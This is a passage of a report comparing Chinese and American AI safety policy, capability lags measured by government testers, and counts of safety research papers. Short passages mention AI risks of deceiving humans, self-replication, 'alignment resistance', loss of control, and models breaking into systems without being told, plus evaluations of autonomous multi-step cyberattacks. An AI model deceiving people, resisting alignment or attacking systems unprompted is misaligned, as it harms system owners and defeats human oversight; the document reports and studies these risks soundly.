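# China and the United States in AI safety: research, standards, institutes and talent compared with the race in capabilities

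## What counts as AI safety in each country

AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and politicians in both countries compete for the lead. Both governments say they want AI to be safe, but they do not always mean the same thing by that, which affects any comparison of Chinese and American papers, standards or institutes.

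### Models, companies and public bodies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its developer trains it by adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The training data for an open-weight model may still be private (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

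A model's capabilities are what it can do, usually measured by its scores on sets of test tasks. Its safety depends on what happens when those capabilities are used. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a thief break in, and it might also break into systems without being told to. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed in 2024 that capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line", though plotting that line would require a single scale for safety, and there is no agreed one. *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast in which the host, Nathan Labenz, reports on two weeks of conversations in China, presents Zhou's proposal as the organizing idea of the Chinese field.

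The leading American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). OpenAI and Anthropic sell mostly closed models. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai (GLM). They have released many of their best models with open weights, though Alibaba has kept some closed.

China's chief AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews AI services before the public may use them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models and helps set standards. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, also writes AI safety standards. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds and evaluates models, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) links several such institutions.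 In the United States, the nearest counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests models and was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

### The word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" tends to suggest protection from accidents, and "security" protection from attackers. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, notes that Chinese AI policy documents switch between the two translations, not always logically. The word covers work as varied as keeping forbidden political content out of a model's answers, protecting systems and data from intruders, making models reliable, and keeping AI under human control.

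A single Chinese document can cover both political content and dangerous model capabilities. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes requirements for generative AI that TC260 issued in 2024. TC260 listed content that incites people to subvert state power among the main risks. It also told providers to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. Searching titles for *anquan* (safety or security) will therefore also return work on censorship filters and network security, but excluding everything that mentions political content would remove the warning about self-replicating models.

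Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and official language, argues that political security comes first. His main evidence is a later standard, which the CAC released in March 2025. It lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also found that 10 of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese "AI safety" pledge in December 2024 contributed to this standard. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had read the pledge as a sign of agreement with Western developers on catastrophic risk. The overlap is a reason not to take the pledge's English wording at face value, but it doesn't prove that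 the signatories meant only censorship, because a company can both filter political content and test for dangerous behavior.

Graylin and his co-author Paul Triolo attended the same conference but came back with different impressions of what "safety" means in China. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described the working definition as security and information control. Triolo agrees that the Chinese term *anquan* has usually meant public safety and social stability, but he thinks the usage is beginning to change.

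A report that CAICT published in November 2025 shows how mixed such a list can be. Two newsletters describe it: AI Safety in China, from the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, and ChinAI, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Under the narrower sense of AI safety, which covers serious harm from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the report's contents divide roughly as follows.

| Item in the CAICT report | Detail | Would an American safety researcher call it safety? | Source |
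|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of very advanced AI | Very severe, unlikely soon | Yes, a central case | AI Safety in China |
| "Alignment resistance" and lapses in value alignment | Models whose aims depart from what people intend | Yes | Both |
| Coding models that write attack code | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts | Yes, as misuse | AI Safety in China |
| Criminal tools spread on open-source sites | One tool took under five minutes to install | Yes, though this tool was technically weak | ChinAI |
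| False statements ("hallucination") | All 15 models tested had rates above 10% | Only where errors cause serious harm | ChinAI |
| Data leaks from chatbots | Likely, less severe | Usually privacy or cybersecurity | AI Safety in China |
| Information pollution | One news platform blocked over 930,000 poor AI-generated items | Usually content moderation | ChinAI |

An American reader would also notice that the report doesn't discuss AI helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The omission surprised Concordia AI, because CAICT's own president had stressed those risks in public. CAICT does acknowledge that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

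CAICT weighs each risk by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and rates loss of control a medium-to-low priority, below chatbot data leaks. Its disagreement with those who rank loss of control first is largely about timing, because someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years could accept CAICT's formula and its judgment of severity and still put loss of control at the top.

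### How American usage has shifted

American officials have also used "safety" broadly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI covered both algorithmic discrimination and biological weapons. In Congress, discussion shifted toward misuse and catastrophe. Wasil and Durgin quote four senators, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, who warned in 2024 that advanced AI could one day help develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had testified to the Senate about threats to humanity as a whole, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio about loss of control. Because Wasil and Durgin searched for statements acknowledging extreme risks in both countries, their collection shows what terms people used but is weak evidence of how widely the concern was shared. They left bias and fairness to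 other researchers, as is now common in the field.

The Trump administration then removed "safety" from the institute's name but kept bias on the agenda, now in the sense of political bias. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance named four priorities, as listed in Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025): American technology as the global standard, no excessive regulation, AI free of "ideological bias", and growth that favors workers. The US government is therefore also concerned with the politics of what chatbots write, though Vance's list is far less prescriptive than a government question bank on socialist values.

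### What the leaders say

Vance opened the Paris speech by saying he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not "AI safety" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on July 17, 2026, in Shanghai. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure "that AI is always under human control", in the words of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also encouraged open source and objected to countries that overstretch the idea of national security. Sheehan takes that objection as a dig at the United States.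 Nine days earlier, Xi had told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", a phrase that Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats as an escalation.

Sheehan traces the "human control" formula to a 2021 ethics document, and Xi endorsed it in 2023. The explicit phrase "loss of control" was newer. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that she knew of no earlier case in which Xi had applied the phrase to AI specifically.

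American leaders said a lot about AI risk in 2026, mostly in September, after a safety researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology. Vice President Vance said the administration was concerned, but that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026) reports both men's remarks. Ten days later, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his Treasury secretary was meanwhile proposing that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents.

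Vance gave the fullest account of the administration's thinking at the end of that month, in remarks reported in *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (IANS, 2026). He said a machine takeover is "just not gonna happen". He did accept that careless developers could build products that hurt people, and he called hacking the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far. He favored better cyber defense, competition and existing product liability law, with regulation later if those fail. He thus accepted misuse and malfunction as risks but ruled out loss of control, the danger that Xi had named in Shanghai. Trump has since acknowledged slightly more risk. In early December he said that "super intelligence", the term his administration now prefers to AI, might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion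 among federal agencies*, 2026).

Labenz compares Xi's speech with Vance's in Paris and finds that Xi sounds like the safety hawk. That is hard to dispute from the words alone, but the remarks were made in different settings. Xi was reading a prepared text to foreign governments he hoped to win over, at the launch of a new international AI organization, while several of the American remarks were social media posts or answers to reporters. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also in the DigiChina collection, suggests that Chinese leaders have more reason to show concern now that their models are near the frontier, but she leaves open whether they will act on it. American concern often comes from outside the White House. For example, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules the day before Trump's post about the Justice Department.

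What Xi meant by "loss of control" (失控) is disputed. Arcesati thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems going wrong, and there is some support for this in the wording. In Sheehan's more literal translation, Xi says that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve, which sounds like a remark about machines. Xi also spoke of "inherent" risks, a term that a 2025 official Chinese framework had used for flaws in models, algorithms and training data. Even so, Arcesati doubts that the speech shows a worry about alignment (making an AI system's aims match human intentions) as safety researchers abroad understand it.

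The more cynical reading is that the control at stake is the Party's control over society. Official usage is broad enough to allow this. Sheehan notes that in the 2010s "controllable" AI meant something like state control over the technology, and that "loss of control" can also refer to industrial systems going wrong. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with content. Labenz calls the cynical reading incomplete rather than wrong. That seems about right, because the speech itself points toward the technical danger, while most of the existing rules regulate what models say. Sheehan expects people across the Chinese system to use Xi's words in regulatory fights and grant applications, so the phrase's meaning may come to depend on which of them succeed.

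### Regulating the service or judging the model

Chinese rules apply mainly to the service, meaning the company's app or website through which people use a model. A company files with the CAC and passes a provincial review, then a national one, before its service is added to a public registry. Labenz reports that Chinese companies with finished chatbots could not launch them for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote the standards. Companies also have duties after launch. Under the 2024 TC260 requirements, a provider had to suspend a user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

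Each of these measures needs a company between the user and the model, and with open weights there may be none. American debate therefore tends to start from the worst case, which is what anyone could do with a model once its refusals have been trained away and nobody is monitoring its use. By that test, a well-policed service offers little protection if the same weights are free to download.

Part of the Chinese reply, as Labenz relays it, is the practical argument that regulation should target the business offering the model, because the largest models have around a trillion parameters and a person in a mental health crisis is not going to run one on a laptop. This is a good argument about harms to ordinary users, but a much weaker one about criminal groups or foreign governments that can rent the hardware. Officials also seem confident that they could recall a dangerous model within China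 by pressuring cloud providers, delisting the model and tracing unregistered operators through their electricity use. Labenz finds this plausible inside China but calls the rest of the world the blind spot, since no other government could do the same.

Closed services also have drawbacks. Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his team came under attack in 2026, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its attempts to use them for defense. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

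China's idea of AI safety may move closer to the American one. CAICT's complaint about criminal tools on open-source sites already concerns what people do with software after its release. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. In July 2026, the press reported that Chinese authorities were considering export limits on the most advanced models. Arcesati cautions that the motive could as easily be fear of leaking know-how as fear of the models themselves.

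## How far apart the two countries are in AI capabilities

Most estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese AI models two to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the tests, the models and the date of the comparison. This capability lag is the time between a model's release and the earlier release of the first rival model with the same score.

CAISI (2026), the US government's testing office, put China's lag at about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was comparable overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On cyber tasks, such as exploiting software flaws, it was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those release dates imply a lag of about six months overall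 and four in cyber.

### How CAISI turns many tests into one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. Some benchmarks are much harder than others, and not every model has a result on every one, so a plain average of percentages would mislead. CAISI instead uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The chance that a model solves a task is

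p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of success at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten and a lead of 200 points multiplies them by about three.

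OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task should be about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek would solve 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time, and on one that DeepSeek would solve half the time, about 93%. When DeepSeek already solves a task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 has almost no room to do better, so the two look nearly equal on easy benchmarks.

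For the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then plotted the models' scores against their release dates and drew a trend line for each country through its record-setting models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines.

### How the choice of tests affects the result

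The lag would look very different if CAISI had used only some of its benchmarks. These are six of the nine for which it published DeepSeek V4 Pro's results:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
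| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair reported faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced high school mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, but finished about 200 points lower overall. The mathematics tests don't separate strong models well. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer is worth more than three percentage points.

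DeepSeek's own technical report used other benchmarks, on which V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then only two months old. Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the DeepSeek results. If so, it didn't pick tests after the fact to make a Chinese model look weak, but the list could still favor the skills American companies train for.

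Private benchmarks generally show a larger gap than public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One explanation is that developers have trained on the public questions or very similar material. The two software benchmarks in the table fit that explanation, since DeepSeek is close to GPT-5.5 on the public one and far behind on the private one. But it can't explain the whole gap, because GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 on public benchmarks too. It scored 39% against 71% on CTF-Archive, and 21% against 41% on ExploitBench, in which a model must build attacks on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Chinese models also seem to fall behind on long practical tasks, whether or not the questions are private.

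The statistics are also open to doubt. Item response theory was designed for human exams. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks usually involve fewer test-takers and far more questions, and that the models' abilities may bunch together. CAISI's version also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is a poor fit when DeepSeek scores higher in mathematics and Claude in programming. The margin of error that CAISI gives for DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, depends on that assumption.

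The narrowing of the estimated gap from eight months to six may not be real progress either, because CAISI changed its tests between the two assessments. The GLM-5.2 assessment used 15 benchmarks and included no results for abstract reasoning, an area where DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

CAISI's cost comparison is easier to criticize. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding those that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token (a short piece of text, the unit in which companies bill). DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a cheap American alternative exists, but it excludes the expensive American models that a customer would save the most by replacing, and it screens candidates with the public tests on which DeepSeek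 looks strongest.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) instead matched models by their skill at cyber tasks and did not filter them by price. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved every time. At advertised prices, the American model cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as the Chinese model at $0.28.

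### Open models, closed models and the date of the count

Other estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 he put the lag at 93 days, though neither model had changed, because his count grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

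Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is the better starting date for comparing countries, and using it cuts the lag to 52 days.

The open-closed gap is a good stand-in for the gap between China and the United States only while the best open-weight model is Chinese, the best closed model is American, and China has no closed model stronger than its best open one. In 2024 it was partly a gap between American companies, since Raschka's list for that year includes Meta's Llama 3.1, which was 71 days behind the closed frontier. Today the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

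The measured gap can depend as much on the choice of index as on the choice of models. Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on one Artificial Analysis index on release, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 and above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Raschka preferred the company's Progress Index because the tests behind the first index change from version to version. On the Progress Index, Kimi had 337 points on December 3 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

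The research organization Epoch AI has a third index, also built from many benchmarks. According to its *Open-weight models* page, open-weight models were about three months behind on average in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On a narrower test of reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months.

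The race looks closest in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which reports that in March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The percentage means little, because only the differences between Arena scores are meaningful. The best models score around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means voters would choose the American answer about 56% of the time, excluding ties. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points higher, the same preference would have been a 1.6% lead. Models that are nearly tied among voters could also differ greatly on hard technical work, such as spending hours breaking into a network, which most people don't use the site to test.

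All these comparisons are less reliable for models that companies haven't released to the public. Raschka counted only public models, and he warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In one well-documented case, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users in April 2026, and CAISI measured it at 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5. Counting Mythos Preview lengthens the American lead, but counting every unreleased model might not, because Chinese companies may hold models back too.

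### The gap in cyber tasks

The most detailed estimates are for cyber tasks, where a lag directly affects safety. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a dangerous skill, their developers can monitor its use, and defenders can use the same models to repair software. This period ends when an open-weight model gains the skill.

In July 2026, UK AISI published test results for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2's lag on both tests was shorter than most of the lags in the institute's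 2025 tests, which ranged from 6 to 10 months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better later that month, in tests that the British and American institutes ran together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 steps on the same network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, however, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest American models did so in an average of 20 of 41 cases. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the other models' scores because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

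Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index by October 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that its score matched that of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) described a shorter gap in one skill. They wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced the same ability in Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true, because a model can acquire one skill without matching the older model's overall score.

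The newest result is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, the Chinese model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so the lag is a little over four months.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, all domains | 8 months |
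| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, all domains | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with public closed models | 64 days at release of the weights, 93 days on December 3 |
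| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, cyber | Over 4 months |

Almost every row of the table uses a different scale, so comparing rows won't give a reliable trend. Following one organization's estimates over time is safer. UK AISI's estimates of the cyber gap fell between 2025 and July 2026, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since then. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap rose slightly, from three months to four.

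Chinese models can keep improving, and the risk can keep growing, even if the lag stays the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro can do things that no model could do in 2025. The practical gap for an ordinary user may also be smaller than the gap in scores, because CAISI and UK AISI switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards for their joint tests, and the public versions keep it on.

### Computing power, models and papers

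The United States has a much larger lead in computing power than in test scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so most of that total is recent. The figures count chips by location, not by user, and a Chinese company can rent computers abroad.

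The United States has seven times as much computing power as China, but its lead in AI capabilities is only months. One likely reason is that matching a result is easier than reaching it first, since the follower already knows that it is possible and often knows roughly how to do it. A follower can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Extra computing power still lets American companies run more experiments and serve more users, which benchmark scores don't measure. American export controls on chips are meant to preserve the advantage in computing power.

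The number of notable models is a cruder measure. Stanford's AI Index draws on Epoch AI's list of models that set records, found wide use or influenced the field. The 2025 edition counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024 and 15 from Chinese ones, and the United States was still ahead in the 2026 edition. But the count favors a country with many active developers, whereas a single company can be enough to close the gap at the frontier.

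China produced 23.2% of the world's AI publications in 2023 and received 22.6% of the citations, more than any other country, according to the 2025 AI Index. But American institutions had more of the 100 most cited papers than Chinese institutions in each year from 2021 to 2023. These figures are weak evidence of which country has the best model, because AI publications include much applied work and the leading companies don't publish everything they know. They are more useful as a baseline for safety research. A country that produces almost a quarter of the world's AI papers and gives safety an average amount of attention should also produce almost a quarter of the safety papers.

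## Counting safety papers

China published about a quarter of the world's English-language AI papers between 2019 and 2024, but only about an eighth of those on AI safety. The United States published a seventh of the AI papers and a fifth of the safety papers. These figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. By this count, the United States had a clear lead in safety papers over the six years as a whole, but that lead had probably become small by 2024. A Chinese count that defines safety differently shows no American lead.

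### How the count works

Analysts compare two countries' research on a subject by collecting papers, picking out the relevant ones, assigning them to countries and counting them. They often also use citations as a rough measure of influence.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) collects its papers in a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, which it assembles from five sources. Its public counts include only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. In the *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the website that presents the counts, ETO warns readers not to draw firm conclusions from them about China's total output. The counts also miss unpublished work, including any research that AI companies keep private.

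ETO counts research as safety research if its main subject is making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". That covers alignment, monitoring and control, unwanted bias, robustness (coping with unusual or malicious inputs) and explainability (showing why a system gave a particular answer). ETO calls the definition "broad by design". A paper on why a program flagged a certain X-ray could qualify, even if it has little to do with serious harm. But the definition leaves out research agendas and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and a paper on public policy is less likely to qualify, even if it is about dangerous AI.

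There are too many AI papers for people to read, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a classifier, a program that sorts them automatically. ETO's *Documentation* for the database describes how staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles and agreed with the staff on 75% of them. ETO then wrote 83 rough sorting rules, most of them searches for keywords or phrases, and trained the classifier on the labels they produced. Compared with human judgments, the classifier was right about 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety research (its precision) and found 79.8% of all the safety articles (its recall).

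These two kinds of error partly cancel out. ETO counts 11,829 American articles. If the error rates hold for American papers, about 8,650 of those are about safety and the classifier missed about 2,200 more, so the true total is about 10,800. The ratio between the two countries stays the same if the classifier is equally accurate for both, but the published error rates aren't broken down by country. If precision were 73% for American papers and 63% for Chinese ones, an apparent American lead of 1.75 to 1 would really be about 2 to 1.

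ETO assigns papers to countries by the institutions that authors list, not by the authors' nationality. A paper by a Chinese citizen at the University of Texas therefore counts toward the American total. When a paper's record lists no institution, the paper counts toward the world total but not toward any country's, so every country's percentage is somewhat too low.

Papers from international companies are harder to assign to a country. ETO takes an institution's country from a public register where it can, so a researcher in California who lists only a Chinese employer could count toward China. Concordia AI, by contrast, left one ByteDance team off its map of Chinese research groups because the people who did the safety work were in the United States.

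ETO uses whole counting, which credits a paper in full to every country that has an author on it. A paper with one author in Beijing and four in Boston adds one to each country's total. This makes the American lead look proportionally smaller. If 2,000 of the safety papers had both American and Chinese authors, giving each country half of every joint paper would reduce the totals to 10,829 for the United States and 5,772 for China, and the ratio between them would rise from 1.75 to about 1.9. ETO also publishes the number of joint safety papers for each pair of countries and year, so readers can make this correction with real numbers.

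### From six-year totals to a single year

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Research Almanac*, last updated in August 2026, covers the years 2019 to 2024.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Share of the world's AI safety articles | 21% | 12% |
| Growth in annual safety articles, 2019 to 2024 | 66% | 365% |
| Safety articles among the most cited 10% of their year | 1,643 | 916 |
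| Citations per safety article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| All AI articles | 261,681 | 459,932 |
| Share of the world's AI articles | 14% | 25% |

Over the six years, the United States published 1.75 safety papers for every Chinese one. That ratio describes the middle of the period better than the end of it, because Chinese output grew much faster. The totals and growth rates together allow a rough estimate for each year. If output grew by the same percentage every year, then

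total = a × (1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴ + g⁵)

where a is the number of papers in 2019 and g is the factor by which output grew each year. American output rose by 66% over five years, so g⁵ is 1.66 and g is about 1.107. For China, g⁵ is 4.65 and g is about 1.36. Dividing each country's total by the sum in parentheses gives its output in 2019, and multiplying repeatedly by g gives the later years.

| Estimated safety papers | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
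|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,510 | 1,670 | 1,850 | 2,040 | 2,260 | 2,500 |
| China | 460 | 620 | 850 | 1,150 | 1,570 | 2,130 |
| American papers per Chinese paper | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

On this estimate, the American lead fell from more than 3 to 1 in 2019 to about 1.2 to 1 in 2024. If each country's output had kept growing at its previous rate, China would have moved ahead during 2025. That is only an extrapolation, and growth of 36% a year is hard to sustain.

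The growth probably wasn't steady. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier release from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reported an especially big jump in safety research worldwide in 2023. But the estimate for 2024 doesn't depend heavily on how steady the growth was. If each country had added the same number of papers every year, the American lead in 2024 would be about 1.3. If output in both countries had stayed flat until 2022 and then risen in two equal steps, the lead would be almost zero. All three estimates are well below 1.75.

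A more serious problem is that papers take time to reach the databases. ETO warns that its two most recent years of data may be incomplete, and 2024 is close to that period. The real gap in 2024 was even smaller than estimated if Chinese papers arrive later than American ones, and larger if they arrive earlier. A direct yearly count would be better than any of these estimates, and researchers can make one using the safety labels ETO has released for OpenAlex, a large open catalog of scholarly work.

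### Why the American share seems to have collapsed

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has published national shares of safety research three times, starting with *The state of global AI safety research*. When the three are read in order, the United States appears to have lost half its share within a few years.

| Years covered | Safety articles worldwide | US share | Chinese share | US articles | Chinese articles |
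|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | About 12,000 | About 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | About 13,500 | About 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 11,829 | 6,772 |

The article counts in the first two rows come from multiplying the world total by each share, and the last world total comes from dividing the national counts by their shares.

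Some of the decline in the US share is real, because safety research grew quickly in other countries. In India, it grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024. This growth is also why China's share of the total did not rise even though its output increased almost fivefold.

But the American counts in the last two rows can't both be right. Moving from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 drops 2018 and adds 2024. American output was growing, so the total should have risen, but it fell by about 1,700.

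The likely cause is that the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) changed its data before the latest release. It rebuilt its records of where authors work. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, this added more than 3.5 million links between papers and countries and corrected others, so some national counts went down. ETO also dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of its publications. A 7% loss would have removed only about 950 of the 13,500 American papers, so the corrected affiliations probably matter more.

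The 40% and 21% figures therefore measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure American decline. The growth rates of 66% and 365% are safer to use because both come from the same release and set of records.

### What citations add

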